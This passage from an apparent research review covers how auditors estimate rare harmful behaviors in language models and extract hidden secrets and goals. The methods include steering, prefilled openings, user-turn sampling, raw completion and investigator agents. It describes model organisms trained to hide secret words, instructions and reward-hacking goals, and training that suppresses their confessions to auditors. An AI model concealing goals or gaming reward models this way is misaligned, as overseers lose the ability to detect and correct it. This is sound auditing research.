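On average this gives exactly the right answer, as long as q can produce every reply that shows B and that p can produce. Angell and colleagues made q by steering the model along a direction in its activations that makes harmful replies more likely. They also tried letting the steered model write only the first tokens and then switching back to the original. This amounts to a prefill whose weight is known. After the switch both distributions are the same, so the later tokens cancel and the weight depends only on the opening:

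P(B | x) = average over s drawn from q of [ p(s | x) / q(s | x) ] · P(B | x, s)

In the earlier example, suppose the steered model opens with s half the time, compared with once in 1,000 for the original. Each reply that opens with s gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Half of all samples start this way and 90% of those show B, so together they contribute 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0009, which matches their contribution under the original model, 0.001 × 0.9. An auditor who always forces the same s can't recover the full propensity this way, because that q never produces any other opening.

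Angell and colleagues used this method to match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They applied it to harmful replies, sycophancy and invented facts. Steering requires access to the model's weights, but they suggest that future versions could need only prefilling and access to output probabilities.

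They then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Even a perfect estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when the same request is reworded. The smallest estimates, some as low as 5 in a trillion, are also hard to trust because nobody can check them by direct sampling. An estimate from 1,000 replies will be too low if the steered model happens to miss the most likely way the behavior arises.

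Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, without steering. They start N replies, each with weight 1/N, and pause them all after a set number of tokens. They group the unfinished replies by the model's internal activations, or later on by a judge's score, so that replies about equally likely to show B are together. They then copy replies in small groups and drop some in crowded ones. If a group has total weight W and ends up with m replies, each gets weight W/m, so the group's total doesn't change. After several rounds, the estimate of P(B | x) is the total weight of the finished replies that show B. This estimate is correct on average however the researchers group the replies.

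The practical gain was modest: the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. On a small story-writing model, the researchers used about a million direct samples to find that toxic stories had a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Their method, with 14,336 samples per run, gave an average of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the estimate itself. Grouping the replies at random was worse than direct sampling, and most such runs found no cases. The difficulty is recognizing a promising beginning before the behavior appears. An auditor who chooses a forced opening also has to guess which beginnings are promising, but has no weights to keep a bad guess from distorting the result.

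Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate the rate of a rare failure by starting from a model where it is common. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without the internal direction behind refusals, and mixed the two models' token scores in varying proportions. As the share of the original model grew, the logarithm of the rate of harmful replies fell roughly in a straight line, so they could measure the rate where harmful replies were frequent and extend the line to the original model. They tested this on requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method identified those that would draw a harmful reply at least once in 100,000 tries as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies. This test measures how well the method ranks requests, not whether its predicted rates are accurate. They also observed the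 straight line in just one small model and have no theory to explain it.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

These methods estimate the propensity on a given prompt. A developer about to release a model wants to know how it will behave across millions of untried prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this from a few hundred prompts. They call P(B | x) the elicitation probability of the prompt x. This probability is very low for most prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few where it is highest. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts.

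Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the values near zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, implies that for many distributions the share of prompts with a score above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a log scale:

log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a < 0

At the level that one prompt in n exceeds, the left side is −log n. Solving for the score and converting back gives a power law:

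−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−1/|a|)

where c is a constant that depends on a and b. For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 1,000 among 1,000. The exponent has halved from 6 to 3. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the highest value will be about 3% among 10,000 prompts and 18% among 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have shown nothing.

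The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test set. In their main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for two Claude models and their base models. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fit.

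Sampling enough replies to measure millions of tiny probabilities would have taken a great deal of compute, so for most experiments the researchers computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer. Its full probability was usually very small, so to predict how many requests would exceed a threshold such as 50%, they measured the probability of a key word in that answer given all the words before it. They note that an attacker could exploit this only if able to prefill the reply. In the notation above, those forecasts are for P(B | x, s), with almost the whole answer forced. Even when they are accurate for an attacker who controls the opening, we can learn little from them about ordinary users.

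In a smaller experiment, the researchers checked the method on 100 to 500 sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any request would exceed 50%. They also tested 100,000 system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no system prompt in the test set had pushed the model past 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points.

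All this assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones. Pernice and Aranguri add that the power law may reflect variation within a particular set of prompts more than any property of the model's replies. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a test set to a widely used product could require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

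In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had access to the real distribution of user conversations. They took conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured 20 kinds of misbehavior this way, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. The two correlated strongly (0.91 on a log scale). When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Overall, though, it predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would match the previous model's. The worst prediction was for a kind of cheating they call calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 replies per 100,000 and found in 35.2.

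Their cut conversations often contain earlier replies by the old model, so the new model continues from turns it did not write. This seems to have added little error. The researchers compared the results with a rerun on GPT-5.4's own conversations and found that most of the large errors came from differences in the test environment, such as tools that didn't work as they do in the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring about realistic histories from a closely related model, but it doesn't apply to an opening that the model would almost never write, which might also lead it to continue as a different persona.

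### Searching for the prompt instead

An auditor can also leave the reply alone and search for a prompt that brings out the behavior. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model, which they call an investigator, to do this. Given a target reply y, the investigator writes a prompt x, and its training rewards prompts that make y likely, that differ from one another, and that read like ordinary text:

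average of log p(y | x) + β₁ · (variety of the prompts) + β₂ · (average of log p(x))

When both constants are 1, the best possible investigator would sample from p(x | y), the distribution of prompts that plausibly came before that reply.

The researchers recorded the target model's replies to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. They then had it write several prompts for each target text and trained it to prefer the more effective ones. At this stage it often learned to ask the model to repeat the target text, much as a leading opening supplies the answer. To discourage this, they ran further rounds with a penalty for prompts similar to earlier ones. For behaviors that have no fixed wording, one model wrote a reply that fit a description, and the investigator then looked for a prompt that would produce that reply.

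With the best of 25 prompts per target, the investigator models got Llama-3.1 8B to support a common misconception in 85% of 3,600 cases, and to match a description from a manual of psychiatric disorders in 81% of 3,804. Taking the best of 25 inflates these figures. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per prompt would produce the 85%. The first-stage investigator, which had only learned to guess prompts, already reached 82% and 76%, so later training added only 3 and 5 percentage points. Some successes are also doubtful. In one, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and the model continued the story. This counted as a false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, though the reply looks more like fiction.

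A search of this kind has trouble getting started when the behavior is very rare. If even a good prompt works only once in a million replies, the investigator almost never sees a success and can't learn which prompts are better. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025) with what it calls the propensity bound, or PRBO. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the formula. For each prompt x, a second model q that shows the behavior more readily writes a reply y, and the investigator's reward is

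λ · S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

S is a judge's score for how well the reply fits the description, and λ sets how much the score counts. The other two terms reduce the reward if the reply is much less likely under the real model p than under q. The average reward is a lower bound because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

log E_p[ e^(λS) ] = log E_q[ e^(λS) · p/q ] ≥ E_q[ λS + log p − log q ]

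If S is 0 for replies that show B and very negative for all others, the left side is approximately log P(B | x). The investigator can therefore improve a prompt by raising the bound, long before the real model shows the behavior in any sample. A forced opening can serve as q. If q always starts with s and then continues as p does, the last two terms reduce to log P(s | x). If every continuation then showed B, we would get P(B | x) ≥ P(s | x), the simple bound from the start of this section.

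The PRBO is only a lower bound, so a high value guarantees that the behavior occurs at some minimum rate on that prompt, but a low value may only mean that q's replies differ from p's. A later version takes the larger of the PRBO reward and the score of a reply from the real model, then subtracts log 2. This lets the investigator learn from natural replies once its prompts begin to elicit the behavior.

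According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page, its investigators used the bound to search for realistic prompts in Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The lab has since extended this work to newer models. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior from six open models. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replies in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. After finding each pattern, they sampled many ordinary replies to estimate how often it occurred, which ranged from about 1% of replies to nearly all of them. They also found that automated searches exploit any gap in the judge's instructions. For instance, an early judge for self-harm counted advice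 to put ice on the skin as self-harm.

These rates are true propensities because no part of the reply is forced. But each is measured on a prompt that a search selected for its effect, and the overall rate also depends on how often users write such prompts. Jones and colleagues warn that optimized searches can find behaviors too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

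*BLOOM-WILT*, an auditing method from 2026, changes both the prompt and how the reply is sampled. At each token, it combines the model's ordinary predictions with those it makes under instructions and a short prefill that favor the behavior being tested, and it excludes tokens that are too unlikely under the ordinary predictions. For one behavior in Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for how strongly the behavior appeared was 51% when the auditor kept the best of several ordinary attempts and 100% with the new method. The ordinary model gave the tokens in the new replies an average probability of 56%, compared with 51% for those in the ordinary attempts. The new replies are therefore at least as probable per token on average, but this doesn't measure how often the model would write them. A reply can consist almost entirely of very probable tokens and still depend on one early token with a probability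 of 1%, such as the word that starts an answer instead of a refusal.

### How often, or whether at all

Sampling is better than forcing an opening for measuring how often a model does something. From a few thousand ordinary replies, an auditor can tell whether a coding assistant fakes test results in 1% or 5% of tasks, which a forced opening can't show. Sampling is also better for behaviors without a characteristic beginning, such as inserting a flaw halfway through a program, because the auditor may not know which opening to force.

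Prefilling is better than repeated sampling for testing whether a model can produce something at all, especially when training has made the model very unlikely to start. If a model begins to admit a secret once in a billion replies, a good chance of seeing it would require about three billion samples, while 20 continuations of a forced opening might be enough. Kaur similarly argues that a test that finds no instances of a rare output hardly changes the odds that the model can produce it, however many prompts the test includes, whereas one reproducible case multiplies those odds by 1/ε. Here ε is the chance that the procedure would have given the same result with a model that lacks the capability.

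For a forced opening, the chance that a model without the secret answers correctly (ε) depends mostly on how much of the answer the auditor supplied and how easy the rest is to guess. Suppose a model that knows the secret would always complete the opening correctly, and the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model knows it. If the secret is one of 100 equally likely words, a correct continuation raises that probability to 92%. If the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, the probability rises only to 18%, because a model that knew nothing would be right half the time.

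The two methods also work well in sequence, as in Rager and colleagues' search for refused topics. If a prefill suggests a behavior but 3,000 ordinary replies to a prompt contain no case of it, the model probably shows it in fewer than one in 1,000 replies to that prompt. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how many people will use the model and how much harm one case would do.

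## Can it recover facts that a model was trained to hide?

Forced openings are best suited to recovering facts, because the auditor can check the answer and can end the opening before the answer begins. Thousands of different words could follow "the secret word is", for example. But an opening meant to bring out a behavior or a value usually contains part of what the auditor wants to find out. To measure how well the method works, researchers need models whose secrets they already know.

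### Three planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model organism, each of which uses information that it won't state. The first, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, plays a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The second, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, receives a hidden instruction with each request, for example to answer in telegram style. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but refuses to reveal it. The third, again based on Gemma, is the model that fits its advice to the user's gender, with one version for women and another for men.

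For the secret word, the training data had 300 conversations that conveyed the word through hints and 150 in which the model resisted attempts to extract it. The gender models learned from 500 examples that conveyed the secret and 225 that protected it. For the encoded instructions, the counts were about 43,000 and 5,000. Each training set also included ten times as much ordinary chat.

They then checked that the models had learned their secrets, since a method can't be faulted for failing to recover a fact the model never learned. They asked the word models for 1,000 obvious hints and had GPT-4 rate how clearly each pointed to the word. They asked the gender models 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on the user's sex, such as which pair of chromosomes the user has. They tested the third model on 20 instructions that were not in its training data.

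The auditor was a language model smaller than the ones it audited, because people may one day have to audit systems more capable than any available auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and shown one exchange per trial. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored the best of those five for similarity in meaning, so the scores for the model hiding the instruction are not percentages of exact answers.

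The researchers used two sets of prompts. Standard prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or what to eat before a run, which the model might use its secret to answer. Direct prompts demanded the secret, and the model usually refused. On direct prompts, the auditor could also see how the model continued an opening that promised the answer but stopped just before giving it. In user-turn sampling, the assistant first declined, and the researchers then started the user's next message with words leading up to the answer.

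The table gives the auditor's scores on direct prompts, in percent. The logit lens turns a model's intermediate activations into next-token predictions, and a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that each stand for one concept.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Forced opening of the answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
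| User-turn sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, related words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Reply with noise added to the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Reply at high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

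Forced openings and user-turn sampling clearly worked best on two of the three models. Noise and high temperature helped a little, mainly because the less coherent text they produced sometimes contained a clue.

The result for the encoded instruction is less impressive than it looks, because the instruction was in the prompt and anyone could decode it from Base64. The forced opening only overcame the model's refusal to translate it, which fits shallow alignment. All ten openings the researchers tried on this model scored at least 98% on the validation prompts.

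The user's gender is a better test because the prompt didn't contain it, but the result depended heavily on the wording of the opening. All ten candidate openings led into a statement of the user's gender, yet their accuracy on the validation prompts ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. The average was about 59%, and chance is 50%. The researchers kept the best opening, which scored 95.5% on new prompts. If the male and female versions of the model are equally accurate, the answer "female" is about 21 times as likely from the female version as from the male one at 95.5% accuracy. At 59% accuracy, it is only 1.4 times as likely.

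The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the right answers. An auditor who didn't know them would have to choose an opening by testing on a model organism and hope it also worked on the real model.

### A word the model would not write

Forcing the opening stopped most refusals but did not recover the secret word. When the researchers sampled 1,000 continuations, the model frequently completed the sentence with a wrong word, often "secret".

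Cywiński and colleagues think the training had strongly suppressed the single English word "gold". That is plausible, because the model had to talk about gold for whole conversations without writing the word. Unlike shallow refusal training, this training applied wherever the word might have come up, so the suppression could persist after a forced opening.

They tested the idea by asking for the word in 20 other languages. The model kept refusing when they only asked. When they also forced the same opening, the success rate rose sharply, apparently because training had suppressed the English token but not its translations. They also describe adding noise to the activations as a useful supplement for this model, but in their main results it raised the success rate only from 4.3% to 4.7%.

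They regard the suppressed word as an artifact of how they trained this model. But a developer could accidentally produce the same effect by training a model never to mention a name. For an auditor, a wrong answer is worse than a refusal because it looks like a confession. Repeating the question in several languages is an easy safeguard. The model is probably drawing on the same fact if its answers agree across languages, but it may just be making them up if they differ.

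### Questions that suit one method or the other

Methods that read activations did poorly on direct prompts partly because a model can refuse a question without using the secret. They did much better on standard prompts. The auditor guessed the secret word 42.1% of the time from the hints alone and 84.0% of the time with the logit lens. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features raised its accuracy on the user's gender from 51.8% to 85.4%. The encoded instruction was harder to recover. The best white-box method raised the score from 23.7% to 48.8%, and the logit lens lowered it to 18.5%.

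As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, which had no secrets. These readings mostly misled the auditor, whose success on the secret word fell from 42.1% to 19.4% with the logit lens and to 8.9% with one of the autoencoder methods. The only gain was on the encoded instruction, where success rose from 23.7% to 27.4% with one method because the original Llama could already decode some Base64. The large gains therefore came from what the models had learned in training.

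Cywiński and colleagues conclude that methods based on prefilling did best in all three settings, which holds for direct prompts. If each method could use the prompts that suit it, reading activations would easily beat prefilling on the secret word, by about 85% to 7%. A reader of their post suggested indirect questions that would make the model recall its secret. One of the researchers replied that such questions work well, but that adding them to the direct set would unfairly favor the white-box methods. That is a reasonable rule for comparing methods, but an auditor doesn't need a fair comparison and can use both direct and indirect questions.

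In the first draft of the study, white-box methods were better at recovering the secret word. But the researchers had trained those models without ordinary chat data, which biased the activations so strongly toward the secret that the methods looked unrealistically good. White-box tools have also improved since then. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave an AI agent a searchable store of activations and the texts that produced them. The agent recovered planted secrets more often than a sparse autoencoder did.

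All of these secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues concede that a person could probably have uncovered them in a longer conversation. A secret that emerges over several stages of training may be harder to extract.

### Censorship that was already there

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics, rather than models with planted secrets. When users ask about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 or the treatment of Uyghurs, the Qwen3 models often refuse, evade or state falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

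The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, ten for tuning the methods and 90 for the test. A refusal scored 50 points out of 100 and a false answer close to zero, so the selection favored questions that the model answered falsely, and Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time on the final questions. This puts forced openings at a disadvantage, because their main strength is getting past refusals.

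To get reference facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and split them into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This gave over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. Each method then produced ten replies to each question, and Gemini marked every fact as stated, missing or contradicted. The table pools the ten replies, counting a fact as recovered if more replies state it than contradict it, and as contradicted if more contradict it than state it.

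| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Forced opening of the answer | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| User-turn sampling | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Raw completion | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| 16 truthful examples in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
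| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Removing the internal direction behind refusals | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Steering toward truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

GPT-4.1-mini itself recovered 97.8% of the facts, which is roughly the highest score possible.

The forced opening in this test was very neutral, since it only turned the question into the start of a statement. For example, when the question asked how human rights groups had described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees, the reply began "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees". The opening added no information to the question, so the extra facts came from the model. The gain was modest, at 9 or 10 percentage points for each model.

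Repeated sampling recovered more facts from Qwen3-32B than forcing the opening did. One ordinary reply stated 44.9% of the facts on average, and one reply after a forced opening stated 52.3%, while ten ordinary replies together recovered 68.8%. If a model sometimes states the truth without a forced opening, an auditor can learn a lot by asking again. But the ordinary replies contradicted 22.2% of the facts more often than they stated them, so an auditor who trusted the majority would have believed something false about those facts.

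With the smaller model, the forced opening turned refusals into answers without making the answers noticeably more truthful. Refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.0%, and the share of answers with at least one false statement was 55% before and 53% after. Among all replies, that share rose from 45.4% to 48.3%, a difference within the margin of error. A refusal can't contain a false statement, so having fewer refusals can raise the overall share even when the answers are no less truthful. In Qwen3-32B, the opening both turned refusals into answers and made the answers more truthful, and the share of all replies with a false statement fell from 36.6% to 29.0%.

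The smaller model also has no non-reasoning mode. When the researchers closed the reasoning section immediately, it still wrote out its reasoning. Casademunt and colleagues say this makes prefilling particularly ineffective, probably because the model can reason its way back to the censored answer.

### The most successful opening was also the most leading

Raw completion recovered more facts than the other methods based on prefilling. The model received a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" evades the question and a commentator says that a more objective system would answer differently. The document ends with the label "Unbiased AI:", and the model then writes as that character.

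This framing doesn't weaken the evidence when the reference fact is a name or a date. The document doesn't reveal the year in which the founder of Falun Gong left China, or that a Czechoslovak charter inspired the Chinese manifesto Charter 08. Other reference facts are closer to judgments. One is that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after Hong Kong police used force in a metro station in 2019. A model could write that without knowing anything about the incident, because the document calls for criticism. The reference facts also come from a Western model, so a character that sounds like Western news coverage will score well. Counting only names, dates and numbers would give stronger evidence of hidden knowledge.

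User-turn sampling worked best on the planted secrets, but here it did worse than ordinary replies. The smaller model wrote very short user messages that rarely contained any facts. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was still censored. The user could reveal a planted secret with just a word or a short instruction, but a user asking about history has little reason to state the facts they are asking for.

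### Honesty, or a failure to conceal

In the method with examples, the researchers put 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions into its context. In Qwen3-32B, this recovered about as many facts as raw completion. But honesty scores also rose notably when the examples were random chat unrelated to truthfulness, and scores started to fall with 32 examples. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from filling the context with earlier conversation, which seems to weaken the trained censorship. They suggest the censorship may not carry over well from single questions to long conversations.

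The results from fine-tuning are less clear. Training on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples, also made the models more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions were the same, so the content of the original answers must have mattered, not just the further training. Those answers came from a Western model and may have taught the Qwen models to answer more as it would.

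A forced opening probably works more like the random examples. It puts the model in a situation that its censorship training rarely covered, and the model reveals what it knows. An auditor looking for a fact doesn't need to know whether the model became more honest or merely failed to conceal it, but the distinction matters to anyone drawing conclusions about the model's honesty.

The researchers also tried raw completion and truthful examples on three much larger models. Raw completion raised the share of recovered facts from 26.1% to 86.7% in DeepSeek-R1, from 41.3% to 91.7% in MiniMax-M2.5, and from 39.5% to 80.5% in Qwen3.5-397B. They didn't test a forced opening on these models. No method removed all falsehoods, but raw completion cut the share of DeepSeek-R1's replies that contained one from 37.6% to 5.6%. For comparison, 3.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies contained one.

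When continuations disagree, the censored model can help an auditor without reference facts decide which to believe. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own ordinary replies as if another model had written them. It flagged 80.9% of the untruthful replies and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1-mini did somewhat better, at 89.8% and 6.1%. Asking the model whether its own last reply had been inaccurate worked less well. The smaller model reported errors more often after truthful replies (51.6%) than after untruthful ones (20.5%). The researchers did not test the classifier on continuations of forced openings, where it would be most useful.

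### Forcing the start of the reasoning

Rager and colleagues forced the first words of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1. Without this forcing, the model often leaves its reasoning section empty and refuses to answer political questions. When they started its reasoning with a few words saying that it knew the answer, the model recalled the student-led protests of 1989 and then described them to the user.

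They also used a forced opening to test whether the empty reasoning causes the refusals. In a balanced set of 300 replies, 96% of the refusals had an empty reasoning section, but 40% of the replies with an empty section weren't refusals. When they forced the section to be empty on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three. An empty section therefore does little to cause refusals, although it usually accompanies them.

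Their main project was to search for topics the model refuses to discuss. Forced openings make the model list topics, and unforced requests then confirm which ones it refuses. The crawler that runs this search starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic", takes up to ten items from each list, drops duplicates, and uses confirmed topics to start further lists. An early version checked for refusals by inserting each topic into a stock question. This missed refusals that depend on how a user asks, such as refusals of incomplete requests, so the researchers had the model write realistic requests instead.

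For Tulu-3, whose training data are public, the crawler found 30 of the 36 topics (31 according to the paper's abstract) within 1,000 prompts, a recall of 0.83. Asking the model what it wouldn't discuss, in many different wordings, found 28 topics with fewer prompts, a recall of 0.77. The forced opening added only two topics because Tulu-3 named most of its limits when asked.

The difference was much larger on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Plain questions didn't reveal the model's refusals about Chinese politics, while the crawler found refused topics such as Taiwan, human rights and censorship. There is no public list of what this model learned to refuse, so the researchers compared the results with published accounts of Chinese censorship. They could confirm each refusal by asking about the topic, but they couldn't measure how many topics the crawler missed.

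The crawler also found refusals that the American company Perplexity had overlooked. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship, and a fixed set of test questions had shown that this worked. But a compressed version of the retrained model still refused to discuss ten groups of political topics, none of which the uncompressed version refused. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to its customers, and it fixed the problem by April 2025.

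Rager and colleagues point out that the crawler can only find refusals that the model can put into words. Tulu-3's training data taught it to refuse when users treat it as a person, for example by sharing a dream or asking it to express curiosity. Neither the crawler nor the plain questions found those topics. A model can follow a rule in every conversation without having learned a description of it, in which case there is no description for a forced opening to recover.

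## Does it reveal hidden behaviors and goals?

A goal is harder to recover than a fact or a single behavior. Many behaviors can serve the same goal, and a model might show all of them without the goal ever appearing in its output.

### An audit of a planted goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues' 2025 audit, which set the pattern for later tests, used a model trained to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from a reward model. People can't rate every reply during reinforcement learning, so developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which an assistant can exploit. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about 52 such mistakes, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to act on these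 supposed preferences and to conceal why. When it added chocolate to a salad dressing, for example, it did so to get a higher score.

Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), user-turn sampling revealed something about the reward model's mistakes in 1.2% of samples. The rate was 11.4% for a form of raw completion in which the researchers wrote a passage about an assistant's strange habits and stopped just before explaining them. For a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample, an auditor would need about 250 user-turn samples or 25 completions of these passages.

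Both numbers are feasible, but the auditor also has to notice the revealing sample. In the replication, one generated user complained about unnecessary decimal places and mentioned studies of AI models. An auditor who already suspected the reward model would find this a good clue, but anyone else could easily overlook it.

Other tools mattered more when AI agents played the same game. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to finding the goal, but outside auditors rarely have either. The researchers had also developed the agents on this game, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

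Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tested forced openings on it. They had Claude question the model over three turns and write the start of some of its replies. At first this readily brought out the goal. The researchers then collected pairs of replies, one revealing the goal and one concealing it, and trained the model to prefer the concealing one. To get concealing replies after a forced opening, they preceded the opening with a warning to give nothing away.

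After this training, confessions fell to nearly zero, even when Claude knew the secret and could force the openings of responses. User-turn sampling and the third-person passages also stopped working, although the training hadn't covered them. The 11.4% in the original audit therefore depends as much on how that model had learned to conceal its goal as on the technique. The goal had not disappeared from the model, since a sparse autoencoder feature still became active where the model exploited the supposed mistakes. The researchers didn't test whether this feature would have led an auditor to the goal.

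### Fifty-six models

Testing a tool on one model isn't enough to tell whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, an invented company's product, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviors. They used two methods to instill the behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, and every combination of behavior and methods gave 56 models.

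The first way to plant a behavior is to train the model on demonstrations, using 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second is to train it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers observed the behavior in PRISM-4. Training on documents therefore gives the model many descriptions of its own behavior, while training on demonstrations mostly gives it examples.

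Many of these models admitted their behavior when asked. To train them not to, the researchers had Claude models try to extract confessions from a model instructed to play PRISM-4, once with forced openings and once without. Another model then rewrote the replies that confessed, keeping any forced opening word for word but finishing the sentence without revealing anything. The milder version of the training taught the PRISM-4 models to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger version, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

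In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that KTO training reduced the rate at which models confessed on test prompts from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on demonstrations, and from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents. The test included forced openings that were new to the models but similar in kind to those in the KTO training. Most imitated private notes or system logs and broke off just before the secret. The low rates therefore show that the models had learned to handle this kind of opening, but the models may still have had the knowledge.

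The researchers later found a mistake in the KTO data. In 11.2% of the training pairs, on average, the reply to imitate was a user's message, so the models had learned to add imaginary user turns to their answers. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The results below come from the corrected version.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the tested model, and in most conditions it also gets one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeds if a judge finds the right answer among them. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

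| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain prefilling, user-turn sampling or raw completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and many varied forced openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and many varied user-turn samples | 53.2% |
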